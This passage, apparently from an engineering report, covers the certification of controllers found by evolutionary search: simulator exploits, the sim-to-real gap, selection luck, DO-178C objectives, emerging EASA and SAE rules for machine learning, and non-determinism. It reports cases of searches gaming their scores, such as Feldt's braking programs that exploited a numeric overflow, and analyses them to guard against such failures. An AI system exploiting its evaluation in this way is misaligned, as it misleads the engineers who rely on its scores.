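| 3.7 | 0.135 | 0.306 | 0.42 s |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.834 | 0.22 s |
| 50 | 0.010 | unstable | 0.03 s |

The cost with no delay equals the delay margin divided by π, so halving the cost also halves the margin. A designer who looks only at the cost will not notice that the margin has shrunk.

One remedy is to make the delay margin an explicit objective. A multiobjective search would then return a range of gains with the cost and delay margin of each, and the designer could rule out any candidate below a chosen margin. Another remedy is worst-case scoring, in which the simulator tests each candidate under several conditions and counts only its worst result. If the conditions are delays of up to 0.2 seconds, the best gain is about 3.7. In adversarial scoring, a second search looks for the conditions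 in which the candidate does worst, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

Algebra proves that both remedies work for this simple engine, but they protect only against the kinds of variation that the designer included. A gain chosen to tolerate delay may cope badly with a sticking valve, and an evolved steel-rolling controller stalled in conditions that its search had not covered. In the cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers usually fixed the problem by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, but somebody had to notice it first. Someone who knows the plant should therefore watch how the winning controller behaves as well as check its score.

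### When the candidate exploits its test bed

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the simulator computes it wrongly. In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve control software for the gear that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software brakes the aircraft by adjusting the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced almost perfect scores immediately, even for heavy bombers.

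The winning programs applied an enormous force. The number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and therefore no stress. The full force would have acted on a real aircraft. Feldt first looked for a bug in the search and suspected the simulator only after finding none. He might have missed a subtler error that produced, say, a 10 per cent improvement.

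Testing candidates on real hardware removes errors of this kind, but a candidate can also come to depend on peculiarities of the hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic case, a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip of many small logic cells, which an engineer can connect in different ways by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

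The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming signal against a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

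A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 tested every candidate on the chip itself. Each five-second test played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and the score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output switched between the two voltages with no visible errors.

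When Thompson examined the winner, he found that only 32 of the 100 cells affected its behaviour. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Engineers who later probed the circuit worked out most of its operation but could not find the source of its timing. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

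The circuit also depended on temperature and on the hardware it ran on. It worked perfectly across the range the chip had been in during the search, about 31 °C, give or take five degrees. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C and later cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output in each case flickered for one of the two tones. The circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent when he loaded the design into a different part of the chip, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

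Later accounts sometimes exaggerate these results. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, but Thompson measured faultless operation over about ten degrees, the full range the population had been exposed to. Another 100 generations also restored perfect performance in the new part of the chip. Still, even a mild dependence of this kind is serious in a safety-critical controller if nobody knows about it, because the manufacturer would not check each copy for it.

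Other researchers had similar trouble when they evolved circuits to produce a signal of a chosen frequency, also running the candidates on real FPGAs. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the evolved circuits produced a multiple of the target frequency, which the scoring counted as the target itself because of aliasing. Their frequency also varied with temperature and with the individual piece of silicon.

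Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A candidate that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly on the others. His paper gives no results for this scheme, and he did not think success was certain, because no set of trials can include every combination of conditions.

### The reality gap in robots

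Robotics offers the best measurements of how much performance a controller loses when it moves from a simulator to a real machine. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits for a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Only two numbers defined each gait, and the score was the distance covered in 10 seconds. The winners of ten separate runs averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but 411 millimetres on the real robot, a loss of 68 per cent. The standard deviation rose from 55 millimetres to 425, so the simulated score was also a poor guide to which winner would go furthest on the real robot.

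Because only two numbers varied, the team could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator's map had four high-scoring areas, but the robot's had only one important one, which partly overlapped one of the four. Within the overlap, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both on the robot and in the simulator, about as far as gaits tuned by hand. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for designing a good gait, but a search guided by distance alone often ended up in areas where the simulator was wrong. Slipping feet and unstable, fast gaits caused most of the error.

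One remedy is to add noise to the simulator. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of how the robot's motors and sensors behaved. In it they evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level.

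The match between simulation and reality depended on how much noise the simulator added, and realistic amounts gave very good results. Noise helps because it prevents the search from exploiting fine details of the simulator. If a network steers by a difference between two sensor readings that is smaller than the noise, it fails in simulation too, and the search discards it. Varying friction, mass or delay at random from trial to trial extends the idea to errors in the simulator's model.

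Noise may not help as much elsewhere. Jakobi and colleagues judged by eye how well the behaviours matched, and say their robot was probably far easier to simulate than many others. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi did not describe a general method for choosing what to make noisy and how. They say these choices are hard to make for a legged robot.

They proposed a different remedy, the transferability approach, in which the search also learns where its simulator is unreliable. It works as follows:

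1. Start an ordinary search in the simulator, with a population of 40 for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, run the candidate that differs most from the others on the real robot, and measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
3. Fit a statistical model to these measurements that predicts the mismatch for any other candidate from its simulated distance, height and final heading.
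4. Treat a low predicted mismatch as a second objective alongside distance.
5. At the end, choose the candidate with the greatest distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

The transferability approach took about ten trials on the robot. The resulting gaits went almost as far in reality as in simulation and beat those from every other method tested, including searching directly on the robot with 20 trials and adjusting a simulated winner on the robot afterwards. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found by this approach covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot, a loss of about 8 per cent.

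The approach gives up some performance in return. The best possible gait covered about 1,500 millimetres on the real robot, and the search did not find it. This trade would usually be worthwhile for a safety-critical controller, since a slower response that engineers can predict is easier to certify than a faster, unpredictable one. But a controller that loses little performance on average could still issue a rare dangerous command, and a method that worked with two parameters in ten trials may need many more trials for a complicated plant.

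Another option is to run the search on real hardware instead of in simulation. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) argues that this bypasses the reality gap. It adds that the machine should be unrestricted and in the environment where it will be used. The model helicopter on its sprung stand did not meet this condition. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists as drawbacks the small number of trials that time allows, wear during the search, and breakages when a poor candidate makes the robot move badly. A genetic algorithm could not safely try thousands of random controllers on an airliner, so in aviation, hardware trials have to come late, with a few candidates that have already passed other checks.

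Few comparable measurements exist for programs written by language models. The lunar-landing program and the traffic-light programs of 2026 ran only in simulation, so their reported scores do not include any performance lost in moving to real use. A simulator provides exact queue lengths at a junction, for example, but a detector in the road can miscount vehicles. Rerunning the traffic programs with realistic counting errors would be an easy first test. A trial at a real junction would still be needed, because real drivers may also behave differently from simulated ones.

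### When the winner was lucky

Even with a complete score and a perfect simulator, a search tends to pick candidates that were lucky. It selects the highest score, and scores usually vary from trial to trial because of gusts, sensor noise or the choice of test conditions. In the first generation of Thompson's experiment, for example, the top-scoring circuit produced 5 volts whatever the input. It could not tell the tones apart and came first only because of noise in the measurements.

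The size of this effect follows from basic probability. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all equally good, and each gets a score equal to its true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one candidate's noise is below x standard deviations. The chance that all 1,000 are below x is then

Φ(x)¹⁰⁰⁰

The winner's luck is the largest of the 1,000 noise values, so this formula gives its distribution. To find the median, set the formula equal to one half. Then Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/1000) = 0.99931, which gives x = 3.20. For the average, let φ be the bell curve whose area up to x is Φ(x). Then

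average luck of the winner = ∫ x · 1000 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹⁹⁹ dx = 3.24

The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, although the winner is no better than the other 999 candidates. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.54 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

In a real search the candidates differ in quality, and the winner is usually better than average. Suppose true quality also follows a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ as the noise. The winner of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6σ above the average, but only half of that lead comes from better quality, and the rest comes from noise.

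Scoring each candidate several times reduces the effect. The average of k independent trials has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so the overstatement also shrinks by a factor of √k. Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates have a true score of 70 and σ is 5. The winner's score averages 86 with one trial per candidate, 75 with ten, and 71.6 with a hundred, but the last requires 100,000 trials in total.

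A fresh evaluation takes less computation. After choosing the winner, the designer discards its winning score and tests it again under new random conditions. The new score averages 70, because the new conditions played no part in the choice. This corrects the estimate but not the choice, so a sensible procedure combines the two remedies. The designer scores every candidate briefly, retests perhaps the best ten at length, picks one, and then tests that one again. The last test is necessary because picking the best of ten finalists again favours lucky scores, though by a smaller amount.

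The helicopter team followed part of this procedure when they retested several leading candidates and kept the most consistent one. Candidates that survive through elitism should also be scored again in every generation. Otherwise, one lucky trial can keep a mediocre controller at the top for the rest of the search.

Luck can inflate the winning score even when the simulator has no random noise. If the search uses the same 20 test flights for every candidate, some candidates will happen to suit those flights, and rerunning them will return the same inflated score every time. The fresh evaluation therefore has to use different flights. Similar candidates tend to benefit from the same flights, so the overstatement is smaller than the formula for independent noise predicts, but it doesn't disappear.

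New trials in the same simulator do not correct the simulator's own errors. Feldt's braking programs could have passed any number of new simulated landings that triggered the same overflow. Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough also takes far more tests than getting an unbiased average.

### Which of these failures hand-designed controllers share

People who design controllers by hand also omit requirements, such as an overspeed limit for a governor, but they bring unwritten knowledge to the work. An engineer asked to design a walking machine would not submit a tower that falls over, even if the contract mentioned only speed. Designers who use a search have to put that knowledge into the score or check the resulting controller against it.

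Engineers also rely on simulators that are partly wrong. Mouret and colleagues see a difference of degree, because most engineers sense what their simulator models badly and avoid depending on it, while an optimisation algorithm does neither. Engineers are also protected by standard design rules, such as the use of a clock and separate modules in digital design, which keep a circuit from depending on the details that Thompson's circuit exploited.

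An evolved controller can be more robust than a hand-designed one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, a task with a well-known hand-coded solution. Many evolved robots reached the light by spinning in loops. This looked inefficient, but Lehman and colleagues report that spinning was less affected by differences between individual robots and still worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-coded controller could not adjust quickly enough.

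Anyone who tries several settings and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. If an engineer tests five equally good sets of gains once each, the best score will overstate that set's performance by 1.16 standard deviations of the test noise on average, so a hand-tuned controller needs a fresh trial too.

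## What do certification rules ask, and do they admit a controller found by search?

Civil aviation authorities certify whole aircraft and engines, and the evidence about a controller's software is part of each case. Developers nearly always assemble that evidence under DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as one way to show compliance. The standard lists objectives, such as showing that the code matches its requirements, but has no rule about where a design comes from, so a controller found by search is admissible if its developer can meet every applicable objective.

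### From hazard to assurance level

The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the system's functions, work out how each could go wrong, and put each failure into one of the five classes described earlier. The most severe class assigned sets the design assurance level (DAL). For an engine governor, one entry might be "commands too much fuel at full speed". If that could burst a turbine disc and the fragments could bring down the aeroplane, the governor's software is at level A.

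| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | statements and decisions |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | statements |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | none |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 | none |

Independence means that someone other than the author of an item checks it. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, and MC/DC, explained below, is its strictest form. DO-178C relies on the rigour of the checks and does not attach a failure rate to any level.

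The level depends on what the software does, whatever technology it uses. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical system that reads airport signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis. They give the same neural network three jobs. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure is minor and level D is enough. If it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, but the pilot can override the brake, they propose level C. If its output helps steer an aircraft without a pilot, they propose level B or A.

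Developers can sometimes lower the level of one part by adding another. Under ARP4754A, the companion standard for whole systems, two independent parts guarding against the same catastrophe may be at levels A and C, or both at level B. An evolved controller could be the level C part if the other part is independent of it. The run-time assurance standard ASTM F3269 relies on a similar division of work.

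### One formula and one network at level A

At level A, the developer starts with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The developer must be able to trace the high-level requirements through the low-level ones to the code, and back again. DO-178C uses the term "derived requirements" for those that don't trace to a higher-level requirement. The developer has to justify each one and pass it to the engineers who assess the system's safety.

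Suppose genetic programming returns the following governor for the invented engine used earlier, where v is the speed as a fraction of the target, e = 1 − v is the error, s is the accumulated error, and u is the throttle setting.

if v > 1.03 and s > 0, then u = 0

otherwise u = 4.0 · e + 2.3 · s

The last line is the PI controller that the genetic algorithm reached in its third generation. Its integral term traces to a requirement that the engine settle at the target speed. The condition v > 1.03 traces to the requirement that speed never exceed the target by more than 5 per cent. The condition s > 0 traces to no requirement, so an engineer has to find out what it does. If v is above 1.03 and s is zero or less, the last line gives at most 4.0 · (−0.03) = −0.12. The throttle is already shut at zero, so the engine gets no fuel with or without the condition. The engineer can delete it and repeat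 the tests. This is ordinary engineering work, though it might take days with a longer formula.

Structural coverage would not have found the redundant condition, though it does test the decision that contains it. Level C requires tests that run every statement. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this here, one with both conditions true and one with both false. But those two tests would also pass a program in which someone had typed "or" instead of "and". MC/DC, short for modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests which show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough:

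| Speed v | Accumulated error s | v > 1.03 | s > 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.4 | true | true | fuel cut |
| 1.05 | −0.1 | true | false | formula gives −0.43, throttle shut |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | false | true | formula gives 1.32 |

The third test exposes the typing mistake, because the faulty program would cut the fuel of an engine that is running slow.

Suppose neuroevolution returns a small network for the same job. It has the inputs e and s, ten neurons in one hidden layer, and one output. Each neuron multiplies the two inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the ten results plus another constant. The network has 41 evolved numbers, but its code is a few lines long and contains a single condition, "if the result is negative".

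A single test can achieve complete coverage at level A, including MC/DC, if its sensor readings make some neurons' results negative and others positive, because the code then runs every statement and takes both branches. Reversing the sign of the 11 numbers in the output layer would make the network command less fuel when it used to command more. The test would fail because the command is wrong, but coverage, which is supposed to show whether there were enough tests, would still be complete.

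A count of the network's behaviours shows how much one test leaves out. Each neuron switches between zero and non-zero along a straight line in the plane of e and s. Ten lines cut a plane into at most

1 + 10 + (10 · 9)/2 = 56

pieces, and in each piece the network computes a different formula. One test samples one of them. With eight inputs, as in the lunar-landing exercise, and 100 neurons in one layer, the same kind of count gives a maximum of about 200 billion pieces, and the code still has only one "if". In conventional software, each of those pieces would be a branch that somebody had to write, trace and test.

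| What DO-178C requires at level A | Evolved formula | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | passes | passes, with the same requirements |
| Low-level requirements | passes once an engineer has written and justified them | fails, since no requirement leads to the individual weights |
| Traceability in both directions | passes line by line | the code passes, the weights trace only as a block |
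| Predictable running time and memory | passes | passes easily, since every step takes the same number of operations |
| Tests of normal and abnormal inputs | passes | can pass, but says little about untested pieces |
| MC/DC | passes, and the figure is informative | passes, but the figure is nearly meaningless |
| Independent checks | passes | passes |

A developer might try to avoid the failures by storing the weights in a separate file. DO-178C allows this for parameter data, which includes controller gains, but the developer then has to verify that each value in the file is correct. An engineer can verify a gain of 2.3 by calculating how the engine responds, but for one weight among 41 can confirm only that it is the number the search returned.

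Both designs can easily meet the formal requirement for independence, but independence matters more when a search is involved. The standard requires different people to write and check an item, but it doesn't require them to use different simulators. In Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, a second engineer who reran the winning controller in the same faulty simulator would have confirmed the impossible result. A developer of an evolved controller should therefore verify it on a simulator or test rig that wasn't used for scoring.

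### Attempts so far

Dmitriev and colleagues chose the level D version of their sign reader to show that a neural network could pass under the existing rules. Level D was a sensible choice because it drops structural coverage and most checks on the detailed design and source code, the objectives that the small network above could not meet in any useful way. The remaining objectives mainly concern requirements, reviews and tests.

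They used a standard object-detection network and froze its weights after training. They treated the training images as part of the network's requirements, which reviewers could check for accuracy and consistency. They found no public collection of airport-sign pictures, so they made 500 with a flight simulator, at four American airports in different weather and at different times of day. They used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for adjusting the settings, and the remaining 150 images for testing. A further test used about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. They required precision above 95 per cent, and the network exceeded 99 per cent on the images used for adjusting its settings.

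Dmitriev and colleagues make a good case that the paperwork for level D is feasible, but their evidence of performance is weaker. They define precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present. This measure ignores false alarms, so a network that also reported signs on empty grass could meet the requirement. They also enlarged the image collection in steps until the network did well enough on the test images. Because the test results determined when they stopped, a fair final score would need new images. They did not test with a real camera or aircraft computer, since they judged that this part would not differ from conventional software. The system was an exercise, and no authority has approved it.

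PilotEye, a commercial camera system developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, has gone further. Its neural network spots other aircraft, birds and similar hazards and alerts the pilot. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that the company was seeking level C approval from both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Regulators had completed two of four audits. The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly, from early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*) to the end of 2025 (AIN) and then into 2026. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote in October 2025 that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aircraft.

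Neither Daedalean nor a regulator seems to have announced an approval since then. The defence company Destinus has bought Daedalean, and Aerospace Testing International reports that the civil work will continue alongside navigation and seeker technology for missiles. Another product may be approved before Daedalean's. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn of a runway overrun as the likely first approvals, followed by traffic detection. All of these systems advise a pilot rather than move a control surface or a fuel valve, so even a quick approval would be only indirect evidence about whether an evolved controller could be certified.

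### The rules in preparation

Since 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, have been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation. They began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Their later presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that a machine produces the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the system has to do, which is also the problem with the small network above.

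The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only models that do not change in service, were trained on examples with known right answers (supervised learning), and have a level no higher than C. Voters at SAE submitted about 1,800 comments on one draft. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026.

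An evolved network would usually fall outside this scope, even at level C. A genetic algorithm uses a score for each candidate, as a reinforcement-learning program does, and isn't given the right command for each state. SAE International and EUROCAE have left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps in June 2027. A developer could evolve a network to imitate a list of correct commands, which would count as supervised learning. But the list would have to come from a good controller, and Hein and colleagues got worse formulas through imitation.

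EASA takes a similar position in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, of March 2024. The paper is not binding law, but EASA can apply it in individual projects. At first, EASA will not accept any machine-learning part at level A or B, and it will accept unsupervised learning, which works without known answers, only at level D. It also bars developers from lowering the level of items inside the machine-learning part. EASA says it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

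EASA proposes learning assurance to replace the missing traceability. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data or scenarios used in development properly represent them, and shows that the model performs well on cases not used in development. For a controller found by search, the simulated trials and the fitness function would replace the training data. A reviewer could ask whether the trials included worn engines, slow sensors and sticking valves, and the trials of the model helicopter on its sprung stand would have failed such a review.

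Defining the operating conditions is harder than it sounds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that developers have no further guidance on how to do it, so it proposes tables for the purpose.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from stored knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. This is the first EASA guidance to cover methods that resemble evolutionary search. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters, a system that clearly makes flying safer could drop one assurance level, unless a failure would be catastrophic.

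EASA's classification by human involvement suits pilots' assistants better than controllers. At Level 1 the person makes every decision, at Level 2 the machine may act while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 the machine has full authority. A pilot can shut down an engine but cannot oversee each adjustment its governor makes, so it is unclear whether an evolved governor would be Level 2 or Level 3.

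Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal sets general requirements for trustworthy AI across aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation.

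EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and forbids learning in service. A frozen controller meets that ban. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter terms. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that AI should meet the same standards as everything else on board. Those terms would rule out an evolved network but could still allow an evolved formula.

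The FAA has no equivalent set of proposed rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours small steps, starting with low-risk uses, and separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The agency settles new questions project by project in issue papers, which record what evidence it will accept from a particular applicant. This leaves more room for an unusual design than a fixed list of permitted methods would, but the applicant can't know in advance what approval will require.

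None of the AI-specific routes with published limits covers a level A controller. A developer who wants an evolved design to control an airliner's elevator would have to use DO-178C as it stands, which favours a short formula that engineers can rewrite as requirements and justify line by line.

### Is a controller tuned offline an AI system?

Whether the AI rules apply depends on how AI is defined. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* presents the agency's classification, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based forms of AI. Read literally, this could classify any PI controller whose gains came from a genetic algorithm as an AI system.

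A more natural reading separates the search from its product. On this reading, a flight computer that searches for a new route during the flight contains a search method, but a governor that multiplies an error by 4.0 does not, even if a search chose the 4.0. The governor can't be excluded only because its search has finished, since a frozen neural network has also finished training and just multiplies and adds, yet regulators treat it as AI.

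The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" and extends inference to the techniques used while building a system. Under this wording, an evolved network is an AI system. An evolved program probably is too, because no person defined its rules. The tuned PI controller is harder to classify, since people chose its structure and used a search to set its two gains.

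The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition are not binding, but they exclude some systems that can infer only in a narrow way, including basic data processing and programs that improve on established methods of mathematical optimisation. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves. The Commission therefore excludes at least one search method, whereas EASA's list appears to cover search methods generally. A PI controller with two tuned gains does very little that could count as inference, so it most likely falls outside the Act.

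For aircraft, the Act works mainly through Article 108, which requires the EU to take the Act's safety requirements into account when writing aviation rules. EASA's own boundary between AI and conventional software will therefore decide most cases. In Issue 02, EASA said it was not targeting rule-based algorithms that were already certified, and promised to define the boundary for each type of AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 contrasts symbolic AI with traditional programs whose rules people wrote by hand and can trace fully. An evolved formula falls between the two, because nobody wrote it by hand, but engineers can trace it once they work out what each part does.

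A sensible boundary would depend on whether they have done that work. It would be odd to require different evidence for the gains 4.0 and 2.3 depending on whether algebra or a genetic algorithm produced them. EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to software tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, which says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

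### Other industries

Other industries also grade their software by risk, but level A, the strictest in aviation, is the least strict for cars and medical devices.

| Industry | Main standard | Levels, from mildest to strictest | Document that deals with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D, set by severity, exposure and how easily a driver could keep control | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) |
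| Industrial plant | IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4, set by how much risk the function must remove | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | class A to C, set by the injury that could result | US guidance on planned changes (2024) |

For cars, ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D, so an evolved network would produce the same uninformative coverage figure as in an aircraft. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on training data and building a safety argument for AI components. The bigger difference is in who checks compliance, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas in Europe an authority approves each type. A proposal to the United Nations forum on vehicle rules, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. Britain and Germany proposed a working group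 on the subject in March 2025.

For industrial plant, IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults during operation at SIL 2 and above, but this does not rule out a controller designed beforehand by search. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a separate category for AI used only while developing a safety system, which fits a genetic algorithm better than anything in the aviation rules. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to check it. A controller with two tuned gains would belong in the easiest class, and a large evolved network in one of the harder ones. However, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides guidance but no requirements that engineers could certify against.

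Medical regulators give more weight to trials on people. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ, which adjusts an insulin pump from glucose readings, after a six-month trial with 168 patients. People designed that controller, but a trial would test an evolved one in the same way. The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it on a plan for future changes to an AI model, then make those changes without a new application. Aviation depends so heavily on tracing the design because no trial like Control-IQ's could show that catastrophic failures in an aircraft are rare enough.

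## Does the randomness of the search stand in the way of certification?

A genetic algorithm run twice with different random numbers usually returns two different controllers. This randomness does not by itself rule out certification under aviation's software rules, which emphasise predictable behaviour, because it does not make a frozen controller behave unpredictably in service. Engineers use the word "non-determinism" for several different things, which can obscure this distinction. Randomness in the search does cause difficulties when nobody can check the result completely, and when the requirements change after approval.

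### Four things called non-determinism

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same outputs. Wilkinson and colleagues define the term in much this way in their study for the FAA, but then avoid using it because every physical system has some randomness, such as sensor noise. They ask instead whether engineers can understand, predict and verify the effects of that randomness. The table applies that question to four cases.

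| Source of variation | Assurance it undermines | What removes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a frozen result | that a second search would return the same design | verifying and archiving the design itself |
| Random numbers drawn in service | that a controller which passed a test will pass it again | removing the draw, or a proof that covers every possible draw |
| Adaptation in service | that the controller in flight is the one engineers tested | freezing it, or a proof that covers every setting it can reach |
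| Rounding and timing differences between computers | that the flight computer behaves as the test computer did | tests on the flight computer, fixed schedules, tolerances |

Human design isn't repeatable either, since two programmers with the same requirements will write different programs. DO-178C requires evidence about the program that goes into the aircraft. For a frozen controller, Wilkinson and colleagues add the precaution of showing that the mechanism for updating the design is disabled, so the controller cannot start adapting again in service.

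Some controllers draw random numbers while they run. Reinforcement learning, for example, can produce a network that assigns a probability to each command and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks a dangerous command in a certain state once in 1,000 draws on average, an engineer who tests that state 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, makes the test repeatable, but in flight the same state may occur at a different point in the sequence and lead to a different command.

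The designer can remove the draw, for example by always issuing the most probable command, and then test the resulting controller. The alternative is to prove that no draw can break a requirement. Suppose the earlier governor with gains 4.0 and 2.3 adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to its throttle setting. In the invented engine, a brief push on the throttle changes the speed t seconds later in proportion to

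h(t) = [ 4.49 · exp(−4.49t) − 0.51 · exp(−0.51t) ] / 3.97

The worst possible sequence of draws always pushes the speed in the same direction, so the speed can stray by at most

0.05 · ∫ |h(t)| dt = 0.05 · 0.34 = 0.017

or 1.7 per cent of the target. The engine's equation is linear, so this deviation simply adds to the normal response, which does not overshoot. The governor therefore stays within its 5 per cent limit whatever numbers the computer draws.

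Rounding and timing affect handwritten software as well. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference hardly affects a PI controller, but the evolved governor in the previous section could cut the fuel when speed exceeded 1.03. Two computers that rounded the speed to opposite sides of that limit would issue very different commands. Programs that run several threads can also read and write shared memory in a different order each time. Wilkinson and colleagues accept such a program as deterministic if its design handles these differences in order properly. They add that exactly when each operation happens probably matters less than finishing the whole computation before its deadline.

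### Controllers that keep adapting

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings in flight based on how the aircraft responds, which could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning Systems*, argues that most of these controllers are deterministic and that the unpredictability comes from the environment they learn from. He thinks it is reasonable to require such a controller to behave predictably given the same initial conditions and inputs, but notes a valid concern about having to restart it in flight.

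Wilkinson and colleagues agree that their example, an adaptive flight controller, is deterministic if engineers know its full starting state, including everything it has learned. In practice, what it has learned depends on its history. Its settings can take infinitely many values, so engineers cannot test them all. They also may not know what output to expect from a given test.

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed 25 items that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires from developers. He judged six harder to provide for adaptive software, including the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. Some developers told him that existing methods could satisfy every item. He agreed that they could write all the documents, but DO-178B had no measure of whether those documents were good enough, and the FAA had never certified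 an adaptive flight controller that could serve as a precedent.

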